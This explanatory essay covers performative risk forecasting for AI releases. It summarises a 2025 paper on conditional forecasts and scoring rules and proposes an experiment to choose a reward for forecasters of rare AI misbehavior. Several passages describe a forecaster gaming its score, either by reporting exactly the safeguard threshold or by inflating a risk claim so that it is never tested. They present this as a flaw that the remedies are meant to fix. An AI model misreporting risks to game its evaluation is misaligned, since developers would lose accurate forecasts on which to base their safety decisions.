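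If the developer adds the safeguard whenever the forecast is at least 5%, no forecast can be correct. A forecast of 5% or more lowers the true risk to 1%, and a lower forecast leaves it at 20%. A forecaster gets the best expected log score by saying exactly 5%, the lowest number that triggers the safeguard. This is risky for everyone else, because a forecaster who slightly misjudges the threshold and says 4% will leave the agent without a safeguard.

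*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that affect their own outcomes. It proposes asking for a separate probability for each action the developer might take, in this case 20% without the safeguard and 1% with it. It proves that a correct set of these conditional forecasts exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If we know only which things can affect which, a correct set is guaranteed to exist only under this condition.

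Conditional forecasts don't fully solve the problem. Boeken and colleagues also prove that applying an ordinary proper score to the forecast for the action taken can't guarantee honesty in general, because forecasters can gain by steering the developer toward the action with the more predictable outcome. If the risk is 4% without a safeguard and 1% with one, honest forecasts lead the developer to release the agent without the safeguard, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.168. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without the safeguard is 10%, the developer adds it. The expected loss then falls to 0.056, because only the 1% forecast is scored and the 10% claim is never tested.

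One of their two solutions pays the forecaster according to how well the developer's decision turns out. The forecaster and developer then want the same action, as long as the developer always chooses the action that looks best given the forecast. But many inaccurate forecasts lead to that same action, so Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus based on a strictly proper score. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions, or the forecaster might steer the developer toward a worse action to collect it. Accuracy therefore earns almost nothing when two actions are almost equally good.

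The other solution is to score the excess loss instead of the total loss, which removes the advantage of a predictable outcome. The judge doesn't know the true probability but can estimate the excess from repeated outcomes. For the Brier score, if an action leads to harm in a share h of n responses and the forecast was p, the estimate is

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in h. This suits forecasts of a rate over many responses, but it can't work for a one-off incident, because the judge needs at least two outcomes for each action taken.

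Neither solution tests the forecast for an action that the developer never takes. If every action has some chance of being chosen, the excess-loss score rewards honest forecasts for all of them. A developer could, for instance, leave a safeguard off for a random 1% of low-stakes tasks. It couldn't responsibly do this for severe harms, so those forecasts would need tests in simulation. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their main condition may be hard to justify. For example, a public warning might make users more careful even if the developer does nothing, and the forecast would then affect the outcome other than through the developer's action.

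An AI forecaster that learns from past releases can have the same problem. Its records would contain many warnings followed by no harm, and if they left out the fixes those warnings prompted, the forecaster would learn to warn less. Training on conditional forecasts avoids this. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of such training finds the correct forecasts and that later rounds leave them unchanged. Their proof requires that their main condition holds, that every action always has some chance of being taken, and that the model has enough data and can express the true probabilities.

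### An experiment to choose the reward

None of these studies trained a forecaster on rare AI misbehavior. An experiment that did would start with a large set of prompts and careful measurements of how often each one leads a particular model to misbehave. The experiment should include behaviors with overall rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The forecaster would see a prompt and a few sample responses, then give a probability of harm.

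Researchers would train separate copies of one forecaster on the Brier score, the log score, the rule with a power of 1.5 and the ratio score with a small constant added to its thresholds. They would set any floor on the forecasts far below the rate of the rarest behavior and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each rule would need at least five training runs. Researchers would also tune the learning settings separately for each rule, because settings that suit one may handicap another.

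The number of harm cases in the training data should vary, perhaps from 10 to 1,000. Some runs would score forecasts against single outcomes and others against the measured probabilities. If a rule worked well only with measured probabilities, the cause would be the noise in single outcomes, and more data might fix it. If it did badly with both, the more likely cause would be which errors the rule penalizes lightly when the forecaster is too limited to avoid them all. Repeating the experiment with larger forecasters would test that explanation, since the differences between rules should shrink as the forecaster improves.

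The final test would use new behaviors and a newer model. The researchers would compare the cost of decisions based on each forecaster's probabilities, at cost–loss ratios fixed before training. A developer would have good reason to prefer one reward if its advantage clearly exceeded the variation between runs and held at the ratios that matter for its own releases.
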